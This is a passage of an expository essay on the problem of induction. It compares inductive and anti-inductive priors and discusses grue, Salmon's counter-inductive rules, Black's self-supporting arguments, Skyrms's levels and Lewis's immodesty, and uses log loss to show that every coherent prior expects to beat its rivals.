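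Statisticians sometimes instead use "improper" priors, whose weights have an infinite total and can rise for ever. Suppose the nth hypothesis has weight n and assigns the observed evidence a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The new weights, n/2ⁿ, add up to 2, so dividing them by 2 gives ordinary probabilities, to which the normalisation argument applies. The first two hypotheses have probability 1/4 each, the third has 3/16, and the probabilities keep falling from there. If the evidence only eliminates some hypotheses and leaves the weights of infinitely many others unchanged, the total is still infinite and the weights cannot be converted into probabilities.

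### Three binary digits

A prior over finitely many hypotheses can rise with complexity all the way to the most complex one, but we still have to decide what complexity is. For example, we could measure the complexity of each of the eight three-digit binary strings by its number of runs, where a run is an unbroken stretch of the same digit. The string 000 has one run, 001 has two and 010 has three.

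An Occamian prior might assign weights of 4, 2 and 1 to strings with one, two and three runs, while an anti-Occamian prior might assign them 1, 2 and 4. The last two columns of the table show what happens when we write the same strings in a notation that flips the second digit.

| String | Runs | Occamian weight | Anti-Occamian weight | String with second digit flipped | Runs after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
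| 000 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 010 | 3 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 011 | 2 |
| 010 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 000 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 001 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 2 |
| 101 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 111 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 101 | 3 |

Both sets of weights add up to 18, so dividing by 18 turns them into probabilities. If the first two digits are 00, only 000 and 001 remain possible. Their Occamian weights are 4 and 2, so a third 0 has a probability of 2/3. Their anti-Occamian weights are 1 and 2, so a third 0 has a probability of 1/3. In this example, the anti-Occamian reasoner is also anti-inductive. The two properties did not coincide for the strictly alternating coin because "it alternates" is a short sentence, but alternation has as many runs as possible.

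After flipping, every string with an anti-Occamian weight of 4 has one run, every string with a weight of 2 has two, and every string with a weight of 1 has three. The anti-Occamian prior is therefore exactly the Occamian prior in the flipped notation.

Someone who had always used the flipped notation would therefore consider themselves an ordinary believer in simplicity. Where we write 00, they write 01. They expect the latest digit to repeat, so they give a probability of 2/3 to another 1. In our notation, the same forecast is a 2/3 chance that the run of 0s will end. Flipping every second digit has the same effect on longer strings, because it swaps repetitions and changes.

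The flipped notation doesn't change anyone's bets. If the third digit is 0, this person loses the same amount in either notation. The choice of notation only affects whether we can tell from the prior's form that something is wrong with it. By contrast, a neutral prior, which gives each of the eight strings a probability of 1/8, stays neutral however we relabel them.

### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman made the same point about ordinary words. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. Every emerald examined so far is green and, if T is still in the future, also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but these hypotheses disagree about the first emerald dug up after T. Goodman called this the "new riddle of induction".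 Even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still have to know in what respect.

John Stuart Mill came close to the problem in the nineteenth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and added that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". Goodman's example makes that difficulty look much greater.

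Goodman argued that whether a predicate is purely qualitative is "an entirely relative matter". He was answering the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a particular time, which laws of nature should not do. He introduced a second word, "bleen". An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before T and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before T and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" contrived, because they would have to mention a time to define it. For them, an object is green if someone examines it before T and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

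The person who expects a white raven after 100 black ones can use the same trick. In Schwarz's vocabulary, a raven is *blight* if it is one of the first 100 and black, or a later one and white, and *whack* if it is one of the first 100 and white, or a later one and black. After 100 black ravens, this person has seen 100 blight ravens. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 101/102 that the next raven is blight, and therefore white.

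Skyrms pointed out that anyone whose prior has some symmetry will expect some past frequency to continue, and this applies to the raven-watcher too. A prior that is exchangeable over blight and whack will not normally be exchangeable over black and white, but de Finetti's theorem still applies to it. So the raven-watcher might have the same kind of symmetrical prior as we do, update it in the same way, and differ from us only about which ravens count as alike.

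Schwarz's objection to Skyrms seems decisive here. Two people can follow the advice "expect frequencies to continue" perfectly, yet one becomes confident that the next raven is black and the other that it is white. The advice is definite only once someone specifies a vocabulary, and the axioms of probability do not supply one.

### Can anything single out a vocabulary?

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often made predictions from hypotheses that use it. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none, so we should project "green". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several criticisms. Two predicates can apply to exactly the same things and yet have different records of use. The rule also seems to count against new scientific concepts, which have no record. Entrenchment is also difficult to use in an argument with an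 anti-inductive reasoner, because it appeals to what people have done in the past, and this reasoner might take a long record of use as a sign that a predicate is about to fail.

Another approach is to prefer hypotheses with short descriptions, but which descriptions are short depends on what the language has short names for. In *Occam's Razor* (2007), Yudkowsky repeats the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein's remark that the simplest explanation is always "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short because English has the word "witch". The usual remedy is to measure descriptions in a programming language, where the description would have to spell out what a witch is and how she does things. However, a programming language could also have a one-symbol command for witches.

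Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, turns this into theorems about universal languages, which can describe every sequence that a computer can generate. Switching from one universal language to another changes the length of any sequence's shortest description by at most a fixed amount, because a description in the new language can begin with instructions for translating the old one. Yet for any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, there is a universal language that ranks their description lengths in that order. This remains true if we keep only the hypotheses that agree with everything observed so far.

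The million hypotheses ranked in reverse order of simplicity are therefore ranked in ordinary order of simplicity in some other language. The normalisation argument and the fixed limit on how much translation can lengthen a description both rule out a disagreement about simplicity that grows forever, but neither limits the size of a finite disagreement. Universal priors face this problem in the choice of a reference machine, the computer whose programs serve as the descriptions.

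Muhlstein also argues that no universal language is fundamentally simpler than the others. Whichever language we choose as the standard, describing any of the others takes extra symbols, so each language comes out simplest by its own measure. This shows that description length alone cannot pick out a language, but it leaves open whether something else could. A language whose short descriptions happen to match the regularities of the actual world would be better for making predictions, even though it has no advantage by this test.

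A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made a similar point by imagining a creature whose prior declines with "foobity", a property that would seem bizarre to us. If the creature has no other concept of complexity, it measures simplicity by foobity and will find that it obeys Occam's razor. The commenter asked whether we might be creatures of that kind. Another replied that we can look at the outside world and see that our razor works. Most people would probably give that reason for trusting our razor over the creature's, but it relies on past success, so it is again circular in the way Hume described.

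### When there are more than two colours

Anti-inductive rules have a problem with vocabulary that is easy to miss in two-outcome examples, such as coins and black-or-white ravens, where "expect the opposite" makes sense. With three or more outcomes, an outcome has no single opposite, and a careless version of the rule contradicts itself.

The philosopher Max Black described a "counter-inductive method" on which the less often something has happened so far, the more often we should expect it to happen in the long run. Salmon (1957) remarks in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* that Black's method "leads to contradiction", but that there are consistent methods with the same general feature. His later book *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* (1967) gives an exact counter-inductive rule: if m of the n observed cases had some property, the estimate of its long-run frequency is (n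 − m)/n, or 1 minus the observed frequency.

Suppose someone draws six balls, three red, two white and one blue.

| | Red | White | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| One minus observed frequency | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2 |
| The same, divided by two | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1 |

The middle row is impossible because the three colours cannot make up 200% of the draws. With k colours, the estimates add up to k − 1, which equals 1 only when there are two colours. For a die that has landed on each side equally often, the rule gives every side a long-run frequency of 5/6, for a total of 5.

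The contradiction is even plainer for single predictions. Salmon also states a rule of the form "most observed As have not been B, so the next A will probably be B". Most throws of the die have not been ones, so the rule implies that the next throw will probably be a one. But most throws have not been any of the other numbers either, so the rule implies that each of the six numbers will probably come up on the next throw. The corresponding inductive rule avoids this contradiction, because at most one of several incompatible outcomes can have happened most of the time.

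This eliminates only a badly written rule and does not prove that induction is better than its opposite. Salmon required estimates to meet what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* calls normalising conditions, which in effect require them to be non-negative and add up to 1. Dividing by k − 1 is enough to meet these conditions, as the bottom row of the table shows, and rarer colours still get higher estimates.

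There is also a fully coherent prior of this kind. We can get it by extending the urn that fills up with the other colour to three colours. The urn starts with one red, one white and one blue ball, and after each draw we put the ball back along with one new ball of each colour that was not drawn. After the six draws above, the urn holds four red, five white and six blue balls, so the chances of drawing red, white and blue next are 4/15, 5/15 and 6/15. Someone who starts with a prior cannot produce Black's contradiction, because the probabilities of all the possible sequences add up to 1 from the beginning.

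The repaired rule still depends on how we divide up the outcomes. With three colours, it gives red a long-run frequency of 1/4. If we lump white and blue together as "not red", leaving two outcomes, the rule gives red 1/2. Anyone who applied the rule both ways would contradict themselves, so they have to choose one set of categories and keep to it.

Laplace's rule has the same weakness. After three reds in six draws, it gives the next red a probability of 4/8 if the categories are red and not red. With three colours, the rule becomes (s + 1)/(n + 3), which gives 4/9. Salmon proposed that a good rule should satisfy *linguistic invariance*, meaning that the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in whatever language we state it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon showed that this condition eliminates all of Carnap's methods except the "straight rule", which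 takes the observed frequency as the estimate of the long-run one. The straight rule gives red 1/2 however we group the other colours, but it is a reckless way to forecast the next draw, since if the first ball is red, it gives the next red a probability of 1.

"Expect the same" avoids contradiction only if we decide beforehand which words it applies to. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), Salmon argues that the normalising conditions and linguistic invariance lead the alternatives to the straight rule into contradiction, and that the straight rule itself avoids contradiction "when suitable restrictions are placed upon the predicates admitted". Grue shows why the restrictions are needed. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, so the straight rule puts the long-run frequency of green emeralds at 1 and that of grue emeralds at 1 as well. If people go on finding emeralds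 forever after T, these estimates cannot both be right, because the first makes nearly all of the later emeralds green and the second makes nearly all of them blue.

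## Can a rule of inference support itself?

Once the vocabulary is fixed, the obvious reason to trust a rule for making predictions is that its predictions have come true so far. Hume objected that this reasoning is circular when the rule is induction. Max Black, who also described the counter-inductive method that Salmon found contradictory, argued in the 1950s that the circularity is harmless. But an anti-inductive reasoner can defend their own rule with nearly the same argument, starting from the fact that its predictions have failed.

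### Black's argument

Black's rule is that if most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B, we may conclude that the next A will probably be B. Now let the As be earlier uses of this rule with true premises, and call a use "successful" if its conclusion was true. The rule then gives:

*Most uses of this rule have been successful. So the next use will probably be successful.*

Black called this a self-supporting argument. Larry Sanger's dissertation chapter *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?* explains why Black thought it was not circular. Black counted an argument as circular only if its conclusion was one of its premises, or if we could not find out that a premise was true without already knowing the conclusion. Neither applies here, because we can check how past predictions turned out without knowing how the next one will.

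The argument does use a rule to reach a conclusion about that rule. Salmon calls this *rule-circularity*, to distinguish it from *premise-circularity*, where the conclusion is one of the premises. Richard Braithwaite had already drawn the distinction, and thought rule-circularity arises only from "the inference-machine becoming self-conscious about the way in which it operates".

Black was right that a rule is not a hidden premise. Henderson illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, in which a Tortoise accepts p and "p implies q" but will not conclude q. Achilles persuades the Tortoise to accept another premise, "if p, and p implies q, then q". It still won't conclude q, and adding more premises of this kind doesn't help. Agreeing that a rule is correct is different from using it, and if every argument needed its own rule as a premise, nobody could infer anything.

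Salmon accepted all this and replied that rule-circular arguments still prove nothing, because bad rules have them too. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of arguing from "if P then Q" and Q to P. Here is an argument in its favour:

*If affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black. Coal is black. So affirming the consequent is valid.*

Both premises are true (in logic, an "if" statement with a true second half counts as true), and the argument uses the rule it is meant to support. The argument is worthless, even though it is as self-supporting as Black's.

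Peter Achinstein also accused Black of circularity, in a 1962 article and again in *Circularity and Induction* (1963). The accusation is hard to answer because someone who doubts the rule has no reason to infer the conclusion from the premise, and someone who already trusts it seems to learn little from the argument.

Black answered the second half of this by arguing that trust comes in degrees. Someone who thinks the rule is fairly good might check its record in new areas and find that it is better or worse than they thought. Salmon left open whether this works, because it requires some initial trust in the rule, and Hume had asked where that trust comes from. Black agreed that self-supporting arguments do not answer Hume, so the two disagreed less than their exchange suggests.

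### The anti-inductive version

Salmon then wrote out the same argument for an anti-inductive rule, on which we may conclude from "most As have not been B" that the next A will probably be B:

*Most uses of this rule have not been successful. So the next use will probably be successful.*

The anti-inductive rule succeeds exactly where the inductive rule fails, so "induction has mostly worked" and "anti-induction has mostly failed" describe the same history. An inductive reasoner and an anti-inductive one can each cite that history in favour of their own rule. Yudkowsky jokes about this in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. When asked why they keep using priors that never seem to work, the anti-inductive beings answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

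Black would have rejected the anti-inductive argument on the grounds that we have independent reasons to think its rule is faulty. Salmon asks what we would say if nobody had noticed those reasons, and whether induction might also be faulty for reasons nobody has noticed.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Black's side with what it calls the Fair-Treatment Principle, under which a way of reasoning is acceptable unless we have specific reasons to doubt it. We have to start from the rules we already use, and without such reasons we may keep using them, even in arguments about themselves. It argues that we have no specific reasons to doubt induction but many to doubt anti-induction, mainly that it has usually led to false conclusions.

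This is a sensible policy for people who already reason inductively. It fails as an argument against anti-induction because its last step again takes past failure as a sign of future failure. The principle also favors whichever rules people start with, so a community of anti-inductive reasoners who followed it would trust anti-induction by default.

### Skyrms's levels

Another way to avoid the circle is to bar any rule from supporting itself. António Zilhão describes such a scheme, which he attributes to Black, in *The Problem of Induction - 4* (2022), a lecture summary from the University of Lisbon. The scheme borrows from the logician Alfred Tarski, who solved the liar paradox, the puzzle about sentences such as "this sentence is false", by sorting statements into levels.

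Level 1 contains ordinary inductive arguments about things like bread and ravens. Level 2 contains inductive arguments about how well level-1 arguments work, level 3 contains arguments about level-2 arguments, and so on. The rules at each level get their support from the level above. There is no highest level, so every rule has support and none supports itself.

Brian Skyrms objected that an anti-inductive reasoner can construct the same series of arguments. At level 1, the reasoner argues that bread has nourished people so far, so the next loaf will not. At level 2, the reasoner argues that level-1 predictions have failed so far, so the next one will succeed. Level-2 predictions have also failed, so at level 3 the reasoner concludes that the next level-2 prediction will succeed.

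Skyrms concluded that a procedure that can justify any rule justifies none of them, and that avoiding circularity is necessary but not sufficient for a good justification. Both conclusions seem right, but they leave open whether the two ladders differ in some other way.

### After success and after failure

The table shows what each of the two rules implies about its own next use, given a good or a bad record.

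| | After mostly succeeding | After mostly failing |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive rule | The next use will succeed | The next use will fail |
| Anti-inductive rule | The next use will fail | The next use will succeed |

Someone who applies induction to its own record will trust it after a run of successes and doubt it after a run of failures, whereas someone who does the same with anti-induction will trust it only while it is failing.

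*Anti-induction and Self-Reinforcement*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a screen that flashes either A or B. Suppose the screen always flashes A and an anti-inductive agent guesses B. Each wrong guess makes the agent surer that the next letter will be B. But if the agent ever saw anti-induction working, it should expect anti-induction to stop working.

The same thing happens with a fully coherent prior. Suppose someone expects draws to follow the pattern of the urn that starts with one red and one white ball and gains a ball of the other colour after each draw. After 101 reds in a row, they give white a probability of 102/103, or about 99%, even though they favoured white on each of the last hundred draws and it never came up.

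Now suppose the colours strictly alternate, starting with red. Each time red is one ahead, this person favours white, and white comes up. After the first red, the person gives white a probability of 2/3. After fifty correct forecasts and one more red, that probability is 52/103, or just over 50%, so the successes have removed nearly all of the person's confidence in white, when they might have been expected to increase it.

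Black wanted to start with a little trust in induction and strengthen it by finding that induction works well. An anti-inductive reasoner cannot do the same for anti-induction, because a good record can never make anti-induction more trustworthy by its own standard.

This does not refute the anti-inductive reasoner by their own standards. While their rule is failing, it implies that it will start to succeed, which is consistent. If it does start to succeed, it implies that its next prediction will fail. This is awkward, but an inductive reasoner has the same problem whenever induction has mostly failed. Because one rule succeeds where the other fails, both reasoners trust their own rules if induction has mostly worked, and neither does if it has mostly failed. The objection that trust *ought* to grow with success is correct, but it assumes induction.

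### Can a world be regularly irregular?

The rules differ more when we look at several levels at once. Suppose the screen alternates A, B, A, B. When the letters are tied, neither rule makes a prediction. Whenever A is one ahead, the inductive rule predicts A, but the screen shows B. Induction about letters is therefore wrong every time it makes a prediction, even though the letters follow a regular pattern.

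But an inductive reasoner can notice that these predictions have always failed and conclude that the next one will fail too, which is correct. The anti-inductive reasoner has the opposite problem. Their predictions about letters are always right, so at level 2 they conclude that the next one will be wrong, and this conclusion is always mistaken. Here is how both rules do once each level has a record to work from:

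| | Screen always shows A | Screen alternates |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, level 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Induction, level 2 | Right | Right |
| Induction, level 3 | Right | Right |
| Anti-induction, level 1 | Wrong | Right |
| Anti-induction, level 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Anti-induction, level 3 | Wrong | Wrong |

If a rule's predictions at one level are always right or always wrong, induction about those predictions is always right, and so is induction at every level above that. Anti-induction is always wrong at these higher levels. A world can therefore make anti-induction right every time at one level, but not at two neighbouring ones.

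This is the best asymmetry available here, but it only covers steady records. If a fair coin determines the letters, neither rule does better than chance at any level. If someone always makes the screen show the opposite of a reasoner's final prediction, the reasoner will be wrong every time, however they combine the levels. We also can't infer from the asymmetry whether a record that has been steady until now will stay steady tomorrow, so it does not answer Hume.

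The levels can also disagree, and the ladder gives no rule for choosing between them. With the alternating screen, an inductive reasoner gets A at level 1 and B at level 2. *Crossing Levels* (Henderson 2023) discusses "meta-induction", which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. If induction about events stopped working and some non-inductive method did better, a meta-inductive reasoner would begin to favour that method, and so would have inductive reasons to stop using induction about events.

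An anti-inductive reasoner could try something similar by applying anti-induction to letters and induction to methods. *Anti-induction and Self-Reinforcement* calls a rule that applies to everything except itself suspicious but not invalid. This reasoner could gain confidence in anti-induction from a good record, which removes the problem with success, but would also lose confidence from a bad one. If the screen has always shown A, their guesses of B have always failed, so they should conclude that the next guess of B will fail too, and expect A. In an orderly world, this reasoner makes the same predictions as everyone else.

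### Is the circle harmless?

Nobody in this debate denies that an inductive argument for induction is rule-circular. They disagree about whether that matters.

James Van Cleve and other externalists think an inductive argument for induction can justify its conclusion. On their view, a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. So if induction is reliable, someone who justifiably believes that it has worked in the past can infer inductively that it is reliable, and that conclusion is justified too. Induction and anti-induction make opposite predictions, so they cannot both be reliable. Externalism therefore implies that at most one of them can justify a belief in its own reliability.

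But externalism does not reveal which one. Salmon imagines a crystal gazer who looks into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing works. The ball shows that crystal gazing will do very well and that science will do badly for a while. An externalist has to grant that the gazer's belief is justified *if* crystal gazing is reliable. William Alston, who defended a similar view about sense perception, admitted that this was "to offer stone instead of bread". Sanger adds that when philosophers notice that a justification depends on a further claim, they normally ask whether that claim is true. An externalist who answers by repeating the circular argument gives them no new reason to believe the claim.

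Alston later proposed a way to tell good circular arguments from bad ones. By using our senses, we have learned how eyes and ears work, and this helps us work out when to rely on them. Crystal gazing might not yield any such account of how it works. The two practices do differ in how much they can explain, and anti-induction seems closer to crystal gazing. But detail alone is weak evidence that a practice is reliable, since a crystal gazer could also report seeing a detailed account of how crystal gazing works.

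According to Henderson, David Papineau grants that the argument won't persuade a sceptic or an anti-inductive reasoner, but replies that it is "not supposed to do very much". People who already reason inductively can use it to check whether their beliefs fit together. The check could fail, because induction could have had a bad record. The objection is that anti-induction passes the same check whenever induction does, so passing is no reason to prefer either one.

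Paul Boghossian limits which rules people may use "blindly", meaning without first having a reason to think them reliable. Roughly, people may use a rule blindly if following it is part of having some concept, and the concept is not defective. For example, someone who never inferred "q" from "p" and "if p then q" would arguably not understand "if". The restriction is necessary because people can invent defective concepts. The logician Arthur Prior made up a connective, "tonk", whose rules let anyone infer any statement q from any statement p, by first inferring "p tonk q" from p and then q from "p tonk q".

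This account works better for logic than for induction. It's hard to name a concept that an anti-inductive reasoner lacks. When they say that the next raven will be white, we disagree, which we can do only if they mean the same thing by "raven" and "white" as we do.

In *Circularity*, Norton (2020) puts the burden of proof on the critic, who must show that a particular circle does harm. Some circles do harm by producing contradictions, as the liar paradox does. Others leave a question open. John Dalton, the chemist who proposed the atomic theory, needed the relative weights of atoms to work out the formulas of molecules, and needed the formulas to work out the weights. He chose HO for water, but H₂O and HO₂ also fitted his evidence, and chemists took more than half a century to settle the matter.

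Some circles also fix a single answer. In a yin-yang symbol with a total area of 1, the black area B equals the white area W, and W equals 1 − B. Each area depends on the other, and both must be 1/2. Norton thinks that evidence in mature sciences is usually like this. For example, historians and physicists have separate ways of dating ancient objects. Radioactive carbon halves every 5,730 years, so physicists can date an object by measuring how much is left, if they know how much it started with. At first they assumed that it started with the same amount as objects formed today, and their dates disagreed with the historical ones. They then used objects of known age to correct the assumption, and each method now supports the other.

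These examples show that a circle can be harmless. But the carbon dates and the historical dates could clash, and did, which is how researchers found the mistake. A rule that supports itself is more like the single equation B = B, which is true whatever B is, than like the pair of equations for B and W. The inductive and anti-inductive circles are both consistent with the same history, so by Norton's own classification they leave the question open, as Dalton's did. More evidence eventually resolved Dalton's problem, but our two reasoners would draw opposite conclusions from more evidence. Norton can reply that he is not defending Black's rule, since he rejects universal rules of induction.

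### Examining a mind with that same mind

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky argues that we should question everything, including Occam's razor and our own brains. We can ask how well Occam's razor has worked, and whether the universe looks like the kind of place where it would work, without declaring any assumption off limits. But we have to ask with the brains we have, because there is no neutral standpoint, and even a decision to trust a computer program instead would be our own.

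When Yudkowsky examines his own brain, he finds reasons both to doubt it and to trust it. Natural selection shaped human brains for life on the savanna, not for mathematics. But it would also have quickly eliminated any brains with anti-Occamian or anti-Laplacian priors, so there is a causal explanation for how human brains could have become roughly right about the world.

He uses causal stories of this kind to separate acceptable loops from ordinary circular reasoning. If someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams, a reader who believes the first claim will also believe the second. But nothing connects the writing to helium, so the paper could be right only by chance. In a follow-up essay, *My Kind of Reflection*, he adds that we may use induction to answer "Does induction work?" but not "Why does induction work?", because replying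 "because induction works" to the second question is circular.

The best objection to the appeal to natural selection is that it assumes induction, which an anti-inductive reasoner rejects. Evolution shows, at most, that inductive brains have done well *up to now*. We also rely on induction to learn about evolution from fossils and other traces. An anti-inductive reasoner could accept that all earlier creatures who reasoned anti-inductively died early, and conclude that the next one will flourish.

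Yudkowsky more or less concedes this. He doubts that anyone will soon find a justification that would convince "an ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness", and says that we could not explain any argument to a rock. His argument is for people who already reason inductively and wonder whether to continue. For them it is a fair test, because it could have had a different result. He says he would have to start questioning induction if the future stopped resembling the past even at the simplest and most stable level and he somehow survived.

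## Why a coherent reasoner expects its own prior to do best

Anyone who estimates how accurate their own way of reasoning is must use some method of reasoning to do it. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis compares this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank each other as well as other products, where you would already have to know which magazine to read to find out which one to read.

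Lewis calls a method *immodest* if someone who uses it to estimate the accuracy of methods will rate it at least as highly as any rival. Immodesty is a poor reason to trust a method, since a crystal ball that shows crystal gazing to be reliable is also immodest. But a lack of immodesty is a good reason for distrust, because if your method implies that another is more accurate, trusting yours means switching to the other. Lewis therefore thought that nobody could stably trust a method that wasn't immodest.

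### Lewis's result and Spielman's correction

Lewis applied this test to Carnap's formula, which adds L imaginary draws to the real ones. He measured a method's accuracy by its average squared error in estimating the proportions in a whole population from samples of a fixed size. He found that exactly one value of L is immodest on any given evidence.

The test seemed to offer a way to choose a method, but Lewis disliked the result. If all the balls drawn so far have the same colour, or nobody has drawn any, the only immodest value is L = 0. This value gives the straight rule, which makes someone who has seen one red ball certain that the next will be red. Before seeing any balls, they are certain that any two will match. If that is unreasonable and every other value fails the test, no acceptable method is left. Lewis kept the test and preferred to blame the measure of accuracy.

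His measure favours jumping to conclusions. Suppose, for example, that someone who follows Laplace's rule, with L = 2, draws ten reds from a very large urn. By Lewis's equation, they should rate L = 0.39 as the most accurate method. If they switch to it, they should then prefer 0.07, then 0.01, and so on towards zero. This happens because after ten reds they expect nearly all the balls to be red, and in an urn like that a bold method learns faster from a small sample than a cautious one. But this compares how the methods would do if they started again with fresh samples, whereas the reasoner needs a method for continuing from the ten reds they already have.

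In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Stephen Spielman argued that correcting a conceptual error of Lewis's makes all the admissible methods in Carnap's family immodest. The correction, as Lewis describes it in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), is to disregard how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. Spielman concluded that the test was useless. Lewis called the correction a remedy for his unwelcome result, and continued to describe immodesty as a condition of stable trust. They can both be right, and Lewis had already said in 1971 that requiring immodesty would get us nowhere if every method turned out to be immodest.

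### Log loss

The same is true far beyond Carnap's family. A forecaster's *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A forecaster who gave probability 1/2 to what happened has a loss of 1 bit, one who gave it 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, and one who gave it 1 has no loss. Losses on successive draws add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence, so we can score a prior one forecast at a time.

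Suppose a reasoner gives the possible outcomes probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and a rival gives them q₁, q₂ and so on. By the reasoner's own probabilities, the rival's expected loss exceeds the reasoner's by

Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

To see that this is never negative, we can use the fact that the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1:

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0

The sums run over outcomes that the reasoner gives positive probability, so the pᵢ add up to 1 and the qᵢ to at most 1. Inverting the fraction reverses the sign of the logarithm, so the rival's expected loss is at least as high as the reasoner's. The expected losses are equal only if the forecasts are identical.

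Every coherent prior therefore minimises its own expected log loss. The proof assumes only that the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, so it applies to priors over whole sequences, including both anti-inductive priors and Laplace's.

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts on which everyone expects to do best by forecasting their own probabilities. Log loss and squared error are both proper. Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), is not proper. Someone who thinks a repeat has probability 2/3 expects an absolute error of 4/9 from forecasting 2/3, but only 1/3 from forecasting a repeat with certainty.

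Immodesty comes partly from our choosing a scoring rule that guarantees it. But an improper rule like absolute error doesn't help the case for induction either. Under that rule, someone who gives a repeat a probability of 2/3 expects to score best by reporting 1, and someone who gives it 4/9 expects to score best by reporting 0, so each reports a more extreme version of the view they started with.

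### Two forecasters and one ball

Take the second draw from an urn, after the first has come out red. The anti-inductive reasoner with the ten-ball urn gives another red a probability of 4/9, and Laplace's rule gives it 2/3. Here are the log losses in bits:

| Forecast of a second red | Loss if red | Loss if white | Expected loss if red has probability 4/9 | Expected loss if red has probability 2/3 |
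|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 (anti-inductive) | 1.170 | 0.848 | 0.991 | 1.063 |
| 2/3 (Laplace) | 0.585 | 1.585 | 1.141 | 0.918 |

The anti-inductive reasoner expects to lose 4/9 × 1.170 + 5/9 × 0.848, or 0.991 bits, and expects Laplace's forecast to lose 1.141. Laplace's reasoner expects to lose 0.918 bits and expects the anti-inductive forecast to lose 1.063. Each expects to beat the other, by 0.149 and 0.144 bits respectively. Laplace's forecast has the lower expected loss if the true chance of a second red is above about 56%. Laplace's reasoner puts the chance above that figure, and the anti-inductive reasoner puts it below.

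Laplace's reasoner expects a loss of 0.918 bits from their own forecast, and the anti-inductive reasoner expects 0.991 bits from theirs. The lower figure is no reason to prefer Laplace's rule, because the difference reflects only how confident each reasoner is. Someone certain that the next ball is red and someone certain that it is white both expect zero loss.

An anti-inductive Bayesian trusts their own prior and can prove that they should expect it to do best. Every other Bayesian can prove the same about theirs, so self-trust cannot help anyone choose between priors.

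### "It has always failed, so it will work"

A coherent reasoner also expects its probabilities to be right on average. If it gives white a probability of 2/3 on many occasions, it expects white on two-thirds of them. If it expected white less often, it would have given white a lower probability.

Nor can they predict which way evidence will move them. In the ten-ball urn, the third ball has a probability of 1/2 of being red. Once the reasoner has seen the first ball, this will be either 4/9 or 5/9, and since the two are equally likely, the average is still 1/2. In general, for any hypothesis H and any set of possible observations E of which exactly one will occur,

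Σ P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H)

Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a *martingale*. Huttegger's *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) describes a martingale as the probabilistic version of a constant sequence, one that is "constant on average".

Yudkowsky's anti-inductive beings keep their priors because those priors have never worked before. Conditionalisation can produce this pattern, even though the previous point makes it hard to see how anyone coherent could give the beings' answer. For example, someone whose prior matches the urn that gains a ball of the other colour after each draw gives white a 2/3 chance after one red. If the second ball is also red, they follow Bayes' rule and raise this to 3/4.

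A coherent reasoner can't treat the failure of their forecasts as further evidence. The colours of the balls already determine which forecasts failed, so the failures add no information once the reasoner has taken the colours into account. Someone who works out the probability of 3/4 and then raises it again because the last forecast was wrong has counted the same evidence twice. The conflict between levels of induction over the alternating screen is also no problem for a coherent reasoner, because they have only one probability for the next letter.

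Yudkowsky's beings also sound used to failure, but a coherent anti-inductive reasoner expects to succeed, and a long record of failure should astonish it. If the first 101 balls all have the same colour, a hundred of its forecasts in a row fail. The prior that matches the urn above gives such a run of colours a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁶¹, while Laplace's prior gives it 1 in 51. After many failures, the anti-inductive reasoner can coherently conclude that its prior will work next time because it has always failed, but it could not coherently have trusted that prior beforehand while thinking it would probably always fail.

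### Certainty about the long run

Coherent reasoners whose priors are countably additive are confident about more than their average score. Paul Lévy proved in 1937 that they must also be certain of eventually finding out the truth about any hypothesis that an endless sequence of observations would settle, such as "the proportion of reds approaches 1/2". They give probability 1 to the claim that, as observations accumulate, their probability for the hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

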